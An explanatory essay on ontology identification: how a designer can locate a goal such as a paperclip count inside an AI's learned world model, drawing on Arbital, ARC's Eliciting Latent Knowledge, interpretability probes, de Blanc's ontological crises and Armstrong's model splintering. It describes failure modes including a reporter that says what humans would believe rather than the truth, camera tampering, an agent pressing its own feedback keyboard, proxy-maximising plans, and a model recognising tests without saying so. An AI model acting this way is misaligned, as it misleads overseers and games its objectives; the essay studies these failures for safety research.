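Unlimited computing power doesn't help with this. AIXI can try every program, but the designer understands only a program's output, the predicted observations. Arbital points out that no general rule translates the rest of an arbitrary program into a statement about diamonds. In its most extreme example, the program simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts the agent's observations. To find the number of diamonds, the utility function would have to locate that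 civilisation and read its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had worked out the number.

The designer can't solve this problem by testing every possible way of reading the program's memory. Suppose the memory has only 20 bits, so it has 1,048,576 possible states, and the designer knows the true paperclip count, from zero to ten, for 1,000 of them. Each of the other 1,047,576 states could still mean any of 11 counts, so 11^1,047,576 readings fit the data perfectly. A faster computer could list more of these readings, but the designer would still need another rule, such as a preference for simple readings, to pick the right one.

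### Models in a language the designer can read

Instead of trying to read arbitrary programs, the designer could limit the agent to models in a readable language. Arbital calls this a transparent prior and gives dynamic Bayesian networks as a simple example. A network of this kind has a list of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and repeats the pattern at every time step. For the factory, the arrows might run:

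condition of the press → result of a stroke → paperclips in room B → paperclips in room A → camera image

The agent finds the causal network that best explains its history, and the utility function traces the arrows in that network back from the image to whatever caused it. This method wouldn't work if the model were an arbitrary program, because such a program has no causal arrows to trace.

The restriction doesn't guarantee a readable model, however, because a large enough network can simulate a computer. Suppose the most direct network for the factory takes 5,000 bits to describe. Another network simulates a general-purpose computer running a program that models the factory, with 3,000 bits for the computer and 1,500 for the program. The second network's description is 500 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^500 times the weight of the first. Its variables are the memory cells of the simulated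 computer, so the designer again has to interpret an arbitrary program. An agent restricted to atomic physics could similarly explain quantum experiments by supposing that an enormous computer made of atoms produces the results.

A direct network can also have its arrows pointing the wrong way. In the factory, the press works with probability 0.5 and the microphone picks up a hum with probability 0.5. The probability of a hum when the press works is 0.8, and so is the probability that the press works when there is a hum. A network in which the hum affects the press therefore predicts the observations exactly as well as one in which the press affects the hum. The agent could tell them apart by playing a recorded hum through a loudspeaker, which would make the press more likely to work only in the network where the hum affects the press.

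Arbital describes the hope that, in a richer language with objects, causes and categories, the best model of the world would already contain diamond as, say, Category #803,844. The designer couldn't know the number in advance but would know where to find the list of categories.

### Searching for something that fits a description

The designer can pick the right category from such a list by describing its structure. Arbital describes carbon in diamond as things made of six small parts of one kind and six of each of two others. Each thing is bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement by shared parts of the first kind. The parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, although the description doesn't name them. A program searches the model for anything that fits the description, and can repeat the search whenever the model changes.

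This description is too strict because it requires six neutrons. It would miss carbon-13, which has seven and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Yudkowsky's own definition allows any number of neutrons.

A description can also be too loose. Hibbard's "the variable that is not observed" worked because his model had just one unseen variable. Suppose the designer of the factory agent describes the count as "the unseen variable that goes up by one whenever a stroke succeeds". If each paperclip weighs one gram, a good model could easily contain several variables that fit:

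| Variable in the model | After nine successful strokes | Two paperclips then fall into a furnace | A five-gram bolt then lands on the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on the tray | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Successful strokes so far | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Grams of metal on the tray | 9 | 7 | 12 |

An agent that maximised successful strokes would have no reason to keep paperclips out of the furnace. One that maximised grams of metal could collect scrap instead of running the press.

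Averaging the candidates wouldn't solve the problem, because the variable that is easiest to inflate would dominate the average. If the agent gave equal weight to paperclips and grams of metal, a kilogram of scrap would score 500, and nine one-gram paperclips only nine. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about ambiguous matches, especially when they favour different plans. But if the instruction to ask them refers to people in the agent's model, the agent also has to identify the programmers in that model.

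Arbital suggests starting with an agent that learns a simple network and pursues a goal about the cause of the cause of its observations. A program would find the relevant variable in whatever network the agent learns. Later versions would let the model change, or make it ambiguous which variable is the right one. The factory could serve as such a test, since the result of a stroke affects the number of paperclips, which affects the image once a conveyor brings them into view.

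A commenter on Arbital's page calls this approach a dead end. The commenter argues that diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which nobody would try with human values. If an agent can learn from its observations what a programmer is, the same learning process should keep that concept up to date as the agent's understanding of physics improves. The commenter still sees a real problem in getting an agent to care about the outside world.

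### Inspection and probes

The programmers could also inspect the finished model themselves. A person who spent one minute on each of the roughly 360,000 numbers in V-JEPA 2-AC's state would need about 250 days without a break, and might still miss a count spread over thousands of them. The programmers might have to start again after a major change to the model. According to Arbital, inspection is workable if people can keep up with the changes, or if routine updates don't change the relevant part of the model.

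Researchers can do much of the searching with a probe, a small function that estimates a known quantity from a network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the simplest kind with a network of three neurons. If their average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the network processes text about cats, those numbers define a direction, and a researcher can measure how far any new state lies along it. To find the paperclip count, an experimenter would record the model's activations in many simulated factories and fit a weighted sum of them to the simulator's count.

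If people supply the labels instead, the probe may find the model's estimate of what people believe rather than its estimate of the number of paperclips.

### A reporter that answers questions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wrote a long report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report describes a network that predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera, and the network's internal state may contain that information even though the predicted video looks normal. ARC wants a way to train the network to report what its internal state contains about events off screen. ARC describes the difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's, and considers it closely related to ontology identification.

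The obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People supply the correct answers for situations they can judge. ARC worries that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor has inferred, while the other, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the sensor data.

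In the factory, suppose the agent also has a vibration sensor whose readings people don't know how to interpret. The two reporters would answer a question about the number of paperclips as follows:

| Situation | Model's own count | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 paperclips in plain view | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both rooms empty and in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A photograph of 100 paperclips over the lens, both rooms empty | 0 | 0 | 100 |
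| A hum and ten strokes, but the vibrations show that the press has jammed | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |

The reporters differ only in the last two rows, where people would give the wrong answer or an uncertain one. Adding those cases to the training data would make things worse, because training on people's answers would reward the human simulator.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference using two Bayesian networks, one for the AI and one for the person. Direct translation converts the hidden variables in the AI's network into those in the person's. The human simulator converts only the observations, then infers the hidden variables in the person's network. In the last row of the table, it enters the hum into the person's network as an observation and applies Bayes' rule as a person would.

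Which reporter training produces may depend on which is easier to learn. A human simulator has to model how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator has to model how the predictor represents the world. The direct translator's task could become harder as predictors become more capable. Giving the people a second camera would help them spot the photograph, but a human simulator could learn to predict what people with two cameras would believe.

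ARC offered prizes for better ideas, and one proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A direct translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a picture of one, while a human simulator gives the same answer for both. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that randomises its behaviour, so its answers vary without being more accurate.

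### Locating the operator's goals

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding a person in the model and inferring what that person wants. The agent first trains a world model only to predict observations. A component called the Agentometer and a program that recognises the operator then estimate how the operator behaves in different situations. The Utiliscope turns this estimate into a probability distribution over the operator's possible utility functions. Finally, a hand-written search looks for actions whose predicted results score well.

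The Utiliscope measures how good the operator's behaviour is at achieving a given utility function U:

intelligence(U) = −log₂(probability that a random policy does better by U than the operator)

It then weighs each U by this intelligence and by its simplicity. In the simplest version, with lengths in bits,

weight(U) = 2^(−length of U) × 2^(intelligence(U))

Suppose the operator is the factory's inspector. One random policy in 1,024 would make more paperclips than the inspector, and one in 16 would make more staples, so the inspector's intelligence is 10 bits for paperclips and 4 bits for staples. If it takes three more bits to describe paperclips than staples, paperclips are still 2^(10 − 4 − 3) = 8 times as likely as staples to be the inspector's goal.

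The formula allows for some irrationality. If the inspector sometimes presses the wrong button, the formula usually penalizes a slightly lower intelligence less than a utility function with a special exception for that button. But a utility function that rewards exactly what the inspector did implies the highest possible intelligence, so only its length counts against it. Gillen and colleagues thought the two factors would probably need unequal weights, which they hoped to determine by experimenting on simpler agents. They ran the method only on a very small example.

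A more basic gap in the proposal is that nobody knew, even in principle, how to list the agents that a neural network represents. Gillen and colleagues warned that the Agentometer might pick out chess programs, thermometers or evolution, which can look more intelligent than people when judged by a simple goal. In notes added to the post, Gillen wrote that the key difficulty in implementing the method was identifying and replacing agents in the model. He had also come to think the main problem was the risk that learned parts of the system would develop goals of their own. Larsen had come to doubt that this type of system would lead to general AI.

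A reader of the post asked why anyone with tools this good would need the mathematics when they could point directly at the relevant part of the model. The objection is especially strong for a paperclip maker, because its designer already knows the goal and a paperclip is probably easier to find in a model than an inspector's preferences are.

### Would reading the world model be enough?

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes the more direct route, arguing that being able to understand and edit an AI's world model would be enough to align it, even if people could not understand or edit its plans or goals. They could define a target using concepts in the model, discard the rest of the AI, and then either train a new policy for that target or write a search algorithm by hand, as in the paperclip maker's design.

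The essay also argues that the world model should be the easiest part of the AI to read. Many other parts have to use it, so its concepts need a consistent format, and anyone who worked out that format could read them all. By contrast, the AI's habits and rules of thumb could each have a different internal structure. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a further reason to expect the world model's concepts to be familiar.

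This assumes that the AI has one world model rather than several. In the essay's example, an AI argues with people and also plays chess. Two separate models would be enough if the tasks never overlapped. But if the AI argues with its opponent during a game, the argument affects the opponent's moves, so the AI benefits from combining what it knows about both.

Earlier language models did not always combine their knowledge in this way. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but did not mention it when asked about Rome. According to the essay, researchers may not yet have found the unified world model, or only more capable systems may develop one.

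Even a perfectly readable model can contain several near-matches for "paperclip", such as the count, the number of successful strokes, the grams of metal, and an estimate of what the inspector thinks the count is. To choose between them, the designer has to create situations in which they differ. If each test eliminates half the remaining candidates, ten tests reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. But if two variables differ only after a paperclip falls into a furnace, the tests can't distinguish them unless someone thinks to include that situation.

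### Board positions, belief states and orbits

The best-known evidence that networks form models of hidden states comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal moves. Its only input was lists of moves such as "E3, D3", without the board. Probes then identified the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights.

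They also tested whether the network used this information. They altered its activations until a probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, and the network's predictions changed to match the new position. This worked even for positions that cannot occur in a legal game. An experimenter could do the same with a suspected paperclip count. Changing it from nine to zero should lead the model to predict an empty conveyor.

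Li and colleagues had to use small neural networks as probes, because weighted sums did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that weighted sums work if the probe looks for "my disc" and "opponent's disc" instead of black and white. The factory model might likewise store the number of paperclips still needed to fill a box, which a designer looking for a total could overlook.

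*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found board positions in a network that had learned chess from records of games. The network also contained an estimate of the players' skill, a latent variable that helps predict their moves. Karvonen could make the network play better or worse by adjusting that estimate.

A paperclip maker needs probabilities as well as single guesses. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for such probabilities in transformers trained on sequences from random processes with a few hidden states. For one process with three hidden states, each belief state (a probability for each hidden state) is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. Weighted sums of the network's activations reproduced this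 fractal. In the factory, the equivalent would be a variable equal to 0.5 before the agent hears anything, 0.8 after one hum and about 0.94 after two independent hums. A utility function could use it to calculate the expected 7.2 paperclips. Shai and colleagues knew what to look for because they had designed the process and could calculate the correct belief states.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network applies its knowledge to a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The formula that best fitted its output was wrong, and more complicated than Newton's law of gravity. Different samples of solar systems also produced different formulas.

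Networks trained on Othello showed a related weakness. When such a network learned a new task, it tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. A probe can therefore recover the whole board from a network that doesn't rely on the whole board when learning a new task. A utility function trained on top of a world model could have the same problem. Even if the model contains the number of paperclips in room B, the utility function could learn to give the same score to any two situations with the same next camera image.

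*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, and even experiments that alter a network, can also yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recalls an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Similarly, if a test has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, applying it to 360,000 unrelated numbers produces about 360 apparent paperclip counts. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. The Othello result passes a basic version of this check, because the probes did far better on the trained network than on the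 random one.

### Reading networks in 2026

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally, and some of the largest teams no longer aim for a complete account. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can't rely on reading what the models write. ARC still pursues the more ambitious goal. According to *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, the organisation is developing ways to explain network behaviour mechanistically, and plans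 to use these explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in ordinary language and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output.

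For the factory, such a tool might produce the phrase "nine paperclips in the next room" and lead a designer to the right activations. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Individual neurons may also be easier to understand than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An earlier project of his at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but *I Can See Everything* points out that the two figures measure different things.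 Cammarata presents his account as a working hypothesis. Some people at OpenAI called the work historic, while a number of interpretability researchers were less impressed.

His account also suggests that whether a concept has its own neuron depends on the size of the network. Among the image networks he trained, a small one might have a single neuron for cars, and a larger one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car. A small factory model could therefore have one neuron for both paperclips and staples, while a large one could have a neuron for each type of paperclip but none for paperclips in general. Even a neuron that responds only to paperclips might indicate that some are present but not how many.

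*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

A paperclip detector used as a utility function has to be more reliable than one used for an audit, because a planner can exploit the detector's errors as well as the model's. If the detector wrongly reported a huge number of paperclips for one candidate movement in 1,000, a search through 8,000 candidates, like V-JEPA 2-AC's, would include about eight such errors. The planner would choose one of those movements over a plan that made nine real paperclips.

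## What happens to the goal when the model changes

A designer who has found the paperclip count in a learned model may have to find it again whenever the agent improves the model. Sometimes the new model keeps the same count in a different place, and repeating the search is enough. In other cases nothing matches the old count exactly, so the designer first has to work out what the goal means in the new model.

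Suppose the factory agent starts with a model in which each stroke of the press produces either a paperclip or spoiled wire. Later it adopts a more accurate model, which describes every piece of wire by the number of bends in it, from zero to three. The utility function still needs the number of paperclips, but the new model has no variable for that. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to its old ontology and has no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer calculate its utility.

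A utility function defined over observations avoids the problem, because the format of the observations stays the same however the model changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, because any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for the agent's effects on the world.

### Translating between two small models

De Blanc wanted a programmer to write a utility function for one model that she understands, and have a procedure translate it to any other model the agent might adopt. His procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, with one column for each starting state. A sensor matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

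The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. To score a new state, the agent looks up the old states that it might correspond to:

new utility(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t | s) × old utility(t)

The new utility function is the old one composed with φ. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, so the names of the states make no difference. If the two models are identical except for those names, φ should match their states perfectly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close.

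To measure how close, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones and is only an approximate inverse of φ. With both maps, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also give similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

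De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all outcomes i, of P(i) × log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. A working press hums with probability 0.8. If a translated model predicted a hum with probability 0.5, the divergence would be 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.32 bits, so the order matters. De Blanc puts each model's own prediction first and the translated one second. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ with the smallest total:

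total = the sum over all actions x of [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version above follows his verbal description of the formula.

### The corridor that turned out to be longer

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and then discovers that it has five. The agent can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere.

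His program used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until it finds no more. Different starting points led to several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere. This was the best φ after ten runs:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
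| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle cell corresponds about equally to the two old middle cells, and every other new cell corresponds to one old cell. Only old cell 4 had any utility, so the bottom row is also the new utility function. The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

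De Blanc considered it barely plausible that the agent should instead stand one step short of the right end, on the grounds that the corridor is longer than the agent thought. This answer fits the sensors poorly. The agent sees the right end from old cell 4 but neither end from new cell 4, so matching the two cells with certainty would make the divergence infinite, and even a 50% match would add one bit to the sensor terms.

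The map back is less tidy:

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, which takes it to new cell 3. The translation maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, the move leads to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability only 0.283. This prediction adds log₂(1/0.283), or 1.8 bits, to the total. De Blanc's remark that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the original state is true of the ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The translation works for this goal because the goal concerns an end that the sensors can identify.

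A goal is less likely to carry over correctly if it depends on a difference the sensors never detect. Suppose one command makes a paperclip in one closed room and a staple in another, and the two rooms behave identically in both models. Swapping paperclips and staples in the translation would leave the total divergence unchanged, so the translated utility function could count staples instead.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped it would prompt better ones. It is too slow for large models because φ has about a trillion entries if both models have 2²⁰ states. He left open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the models divide time into different steps, or if their states are continuous. He also wondered whether to separate the choice of model from uncertainty about the state at all. A designer could instead use one large model, assign utilities to some of its states, and have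 the agent generalise to the others.

Many models describe a state by a list of features, so a translation between them can be more compact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that converts the feature values in one ontology exactly into those in another. For example, if the new model counts steel and plastic paperclips separately, the old count is the sum of the two. Such a function doesn't always exist, but de Blanc's method still gives an answer when the match is imperfect.

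### An agent that can only believe in atoms

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital describes an agent that loses its goal without any visible crisis. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, all in the same readable format. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. The agent can also convert the simulated light that reaches its camera into camera data.

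At first this works, because the simplest universe that fits the observations contains the agent's surroundings, with carbon atoms where the real ones are. Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which simple classical rules predict badly. It can't adopt quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses is a quantum universe. But a universe of classical atoms can contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera.

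This hypothesis is longer, since it has to describe both the computer and its program. Suppose it takes 12,000 bits, and the direct description of a classical world takes 10,000. The direct description then starts with 2^2,000 times the weight. If it gives even odds to experimental results that quantum physics predicts almost with certainty, its relative weight roughly halves with each result. The two hypotheses are about equally probable after 2,000 results, and after 2,100 the giant-computer hypothesis is about 2^100 times as probable as the direct description.

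The agent now believes that the diamonds around it are patterns in the computer's memory. These patterns contain no objects of type 6, so making more of them does not increase the agent's utility. Only atoms in the outside universe, including those of the computer itself, count toward that utility.

The direct description still has a probability of about 2^(−100), or 8 × 10^(−31), and if it is true, ordinary diamonds count. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, so making a kilogram has an expected value of about 0.00004 atoms. If some odd series of actions had a one-in-10,000 chance of adding a single atom of diamond to the outside universe, the agent would prefer that to making the kilogram. Arbital doesn't predict what such an agent would do.

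Arbital also describes the failure using a different agent, one that believes in quantum physics but gives the same utility to every universe that isn't made of basic atoms. Those universes can't affect its choice between plans, so it behaves exactly as if it thought them impossible. In that sense, the programmers built an agent that cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist.

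The common-sense response is for the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, which calls this step utility rebinding, nobody has a formula for it. De Blanc's method is a candidate for small models, but it needs the new model as an input, and the atomic agent never considers a new model.

Today's programmers could include quantum fields from the start, but physicists have worked with them for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. According to Arbital, a real diamond maker would probably run into the problem long before it made discoveries in physics, because it would find more efficient ways to represent the diamonds it already knew about. The factory agent could therefore run into the same problem after an ordinary round of training.

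### Is carbon-14 carbon?

A more detailed model can also separate things that the old one grouped together. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons. A programmer who knew only about atoms never had to say whether it counts. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes it, but he could write that definition only because he knew about protons.

In the factory, the question is whether a piece of wire with two bends is a paperclip. Suppose the press has a slow and a fast setting:

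| Setting | Pieces with three bends | Pieces with two bends | Paperclips, if two bends are too few | Paperclips, if two bends are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Fast | 4 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

A person sorting the output by hand could put borderline pieces in a separate pile. But a paperclip maker chooses its plans by the paperclip count, so whether a piece with two bends counts as a paperclip determines which setting it uses, and most of its output could be borderline pieces.

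The agent can measure how many sheets of paper each piece holds, but no measurement can establish how many sheets are enough. Arbital argues that rebinding a goal therefore settles questions of value, and compares the case of carbon-14 to that of chimpanzees. Suppose somebody who cares about persons has only ever thought about whole human beings, and then learns that minds consist of parts, many of which chimpanzees share. They now have to decide whether chimpanzees matter in the same way. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of brain regions implies an answer, whether or not its author notices.

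Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, holds a similar view about happiness. Today, happy people usually have friends, health, freedom and a continuous sense of who they are. He thinks that if an advanced AI could create beings with only some of these, there would be no fact about which of them were really happy, and people would have to decide which ones the word covers.

Some borderline cases matter less than others. Carbon-14 is so rare in nature that a diamond maker could leave it out and lose almost nothing. Arbital suggests a formula that would carry over the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and flag the rest. In the factory, counting only pieces with three bends would guarantee nine undisputed paperclips but might miss six more.

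### Some crises are harder than others

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that people have been treating several problems as one. In the easiest cases, a bridge law connects a term in the old theory to terms in the new one, as the molecular theory of heat does for temperature. Other categories have many realisations. Pain may be one state in a human brain and another in a chimpanzee's, so a bridge law that covered only humans would miss some cases. Changes of context can also matter, even if the model's level of detail stays the same. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another.

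A goal can also turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist. Pärnpuu's example is a system that has to find the sister of someone who has none. That system should presumably give up and report the mistake. The atomic agent's goal has the same problem if "carbon" has to mean an indivisible atom, but here the programmers would rather the agent found the nearest thing that does exist.

Pärnpuu also reproduces Armstrong's 2011 ranking of how dangerous different outcomes would be. Armstrong rates an agent that can no longer make sense of the world as harmless. He rates one with a completely scrambled goal as very dangerous if it can still act on that goal, though people may notice the change. He gives the highest danger rating to a goal with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect. For example, a factory that produced a growing share of two-bend pieces might run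 for months before anyone looked closely, while one that stopped would attract attention at once.

### Asking the programmers

An agent that recognises an ambiguity could ask what its programmers meant. In the factory, suppose it considers both rulings on two-bend pieces equally likely. Without asking, it expects 9 paperclips from the slow setting and 9.5 from the fast one, so it chooses the fast one. If it asks first, it can use the slow setting after one answer and the fast setting after the other, which raises the expected number to 12, a gain of 2.5 paperclips.

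This assumes that the agent notices the ambiguity, and the atomic agent wouldn't. If the agent's old model describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, the agent also loses track of the people it should ask. The designer could instead tell it to accept answers from a particular keyboard, since the format of its sensor data doesn't change. But then the answer is another observation, which the agent may be able to produce by pressing the keys itself.

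The programmers also have to understand the question. They can easily answer "Are two bends enough?", but they might not be able to answer with confidence when the question is about a variable that no human theory contains.

### Choosing a concept that will survive

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that their theorem on natural latents could show in advance which concepts will carry over to future theories. The person using the old theory doesn't need to know what the new one will look like.

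The number of paperclips on a tray is a natural latent of two images of the tray, one taken before somebody shakes it and one after. Suppose the agent replaces its model of whole paperclips with a model of wire, or even of atoms. If the new model makes the same predictions about the two images and its variables account for everything the images have in common, those variables must determine the old count. A designer who defined the goal in terms of this count would know that the new model still contained the information, although the theorem doesn't provide a way to extract it.

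The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions, which is a strict requirement because an agent usually changes its model to predict better. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will see the right end after three moves, and the new model predicts that it will take four. So the theorem doesn't apply to observations of that walk, although it might apply to a narrower set of observations on which the models agree. The approximate version allows for errors in the latents, but it still assumes that the models agree on the observations.

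The guarantee also applies to the old concept's mistakes. If the camera could never tell two bends from three, the old count included both kinds of piece, and the translated count will too. It will match the old model but perhaps not what the designer wanted.

### Model splintering

In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Armstrong said that model splintering happens when the concepts behind a goal stop working. He compared it to physicists giving up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Their earlier results weren't all wrong, but somebody had to extend them to a new framework. Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, is an attempt to do the same for a goal.

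In his formal account, a model consists of a set of features, the situations in which it applies, and the probabilities it assigns. A new model refines an old one if it covers the same situations and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. The old goal can then have many versions in terms of the new features. Suppose that every paperclip so far has been shiny, has had three bends and has held paper, and that nothing else has had any of these properties. The old count is then equal to

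a × (number of shiny objects) + b × (number with three bends) + c × (number that hold paper)

for any weights a, b and c that add up to 1. Now a plastic paperclip arrives, which has three bends and holds paper but isn't shiny. It counts as 1 − a paperclips, which is zero if the original goal was about shininess and one if shininess was irrelevant. The goal has splintered, because versions that agreed on every earlier case now disagree.

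Armstrong has to restrict this to simple versions of the goal. Otherwise "all the paperclips except that one" would count as a rival version, and every goal would splinter as soon as the agent saw anything new. He leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to tolerate. If those questions were settled, an agent could use splintering as a signal to become more cautious or ask for help. Ordinary AIXI has no such signal, because it moves from a classical to a quantum description by shifting weight from some programs to others, as it does after every observation.

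The best-known test of the idea uses the video game CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still ran skilfully to the right and often missed the coin, because going to the right had earned the same rewards in training as going for the coin.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an algorithm for concept extrapolation, called ACE, to this problem. After training on the original levels, ACE explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no rewards. It compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring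 image for each candidate and picked the right goal. The agent then practised on the new levels, scoring itself by that goal. The table gives results on 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one choice by a person | 71.7% |

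More than half the levels can be won by accident, so the 16-point difference between the first and last rows is a better measure of success than the 71.7%. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

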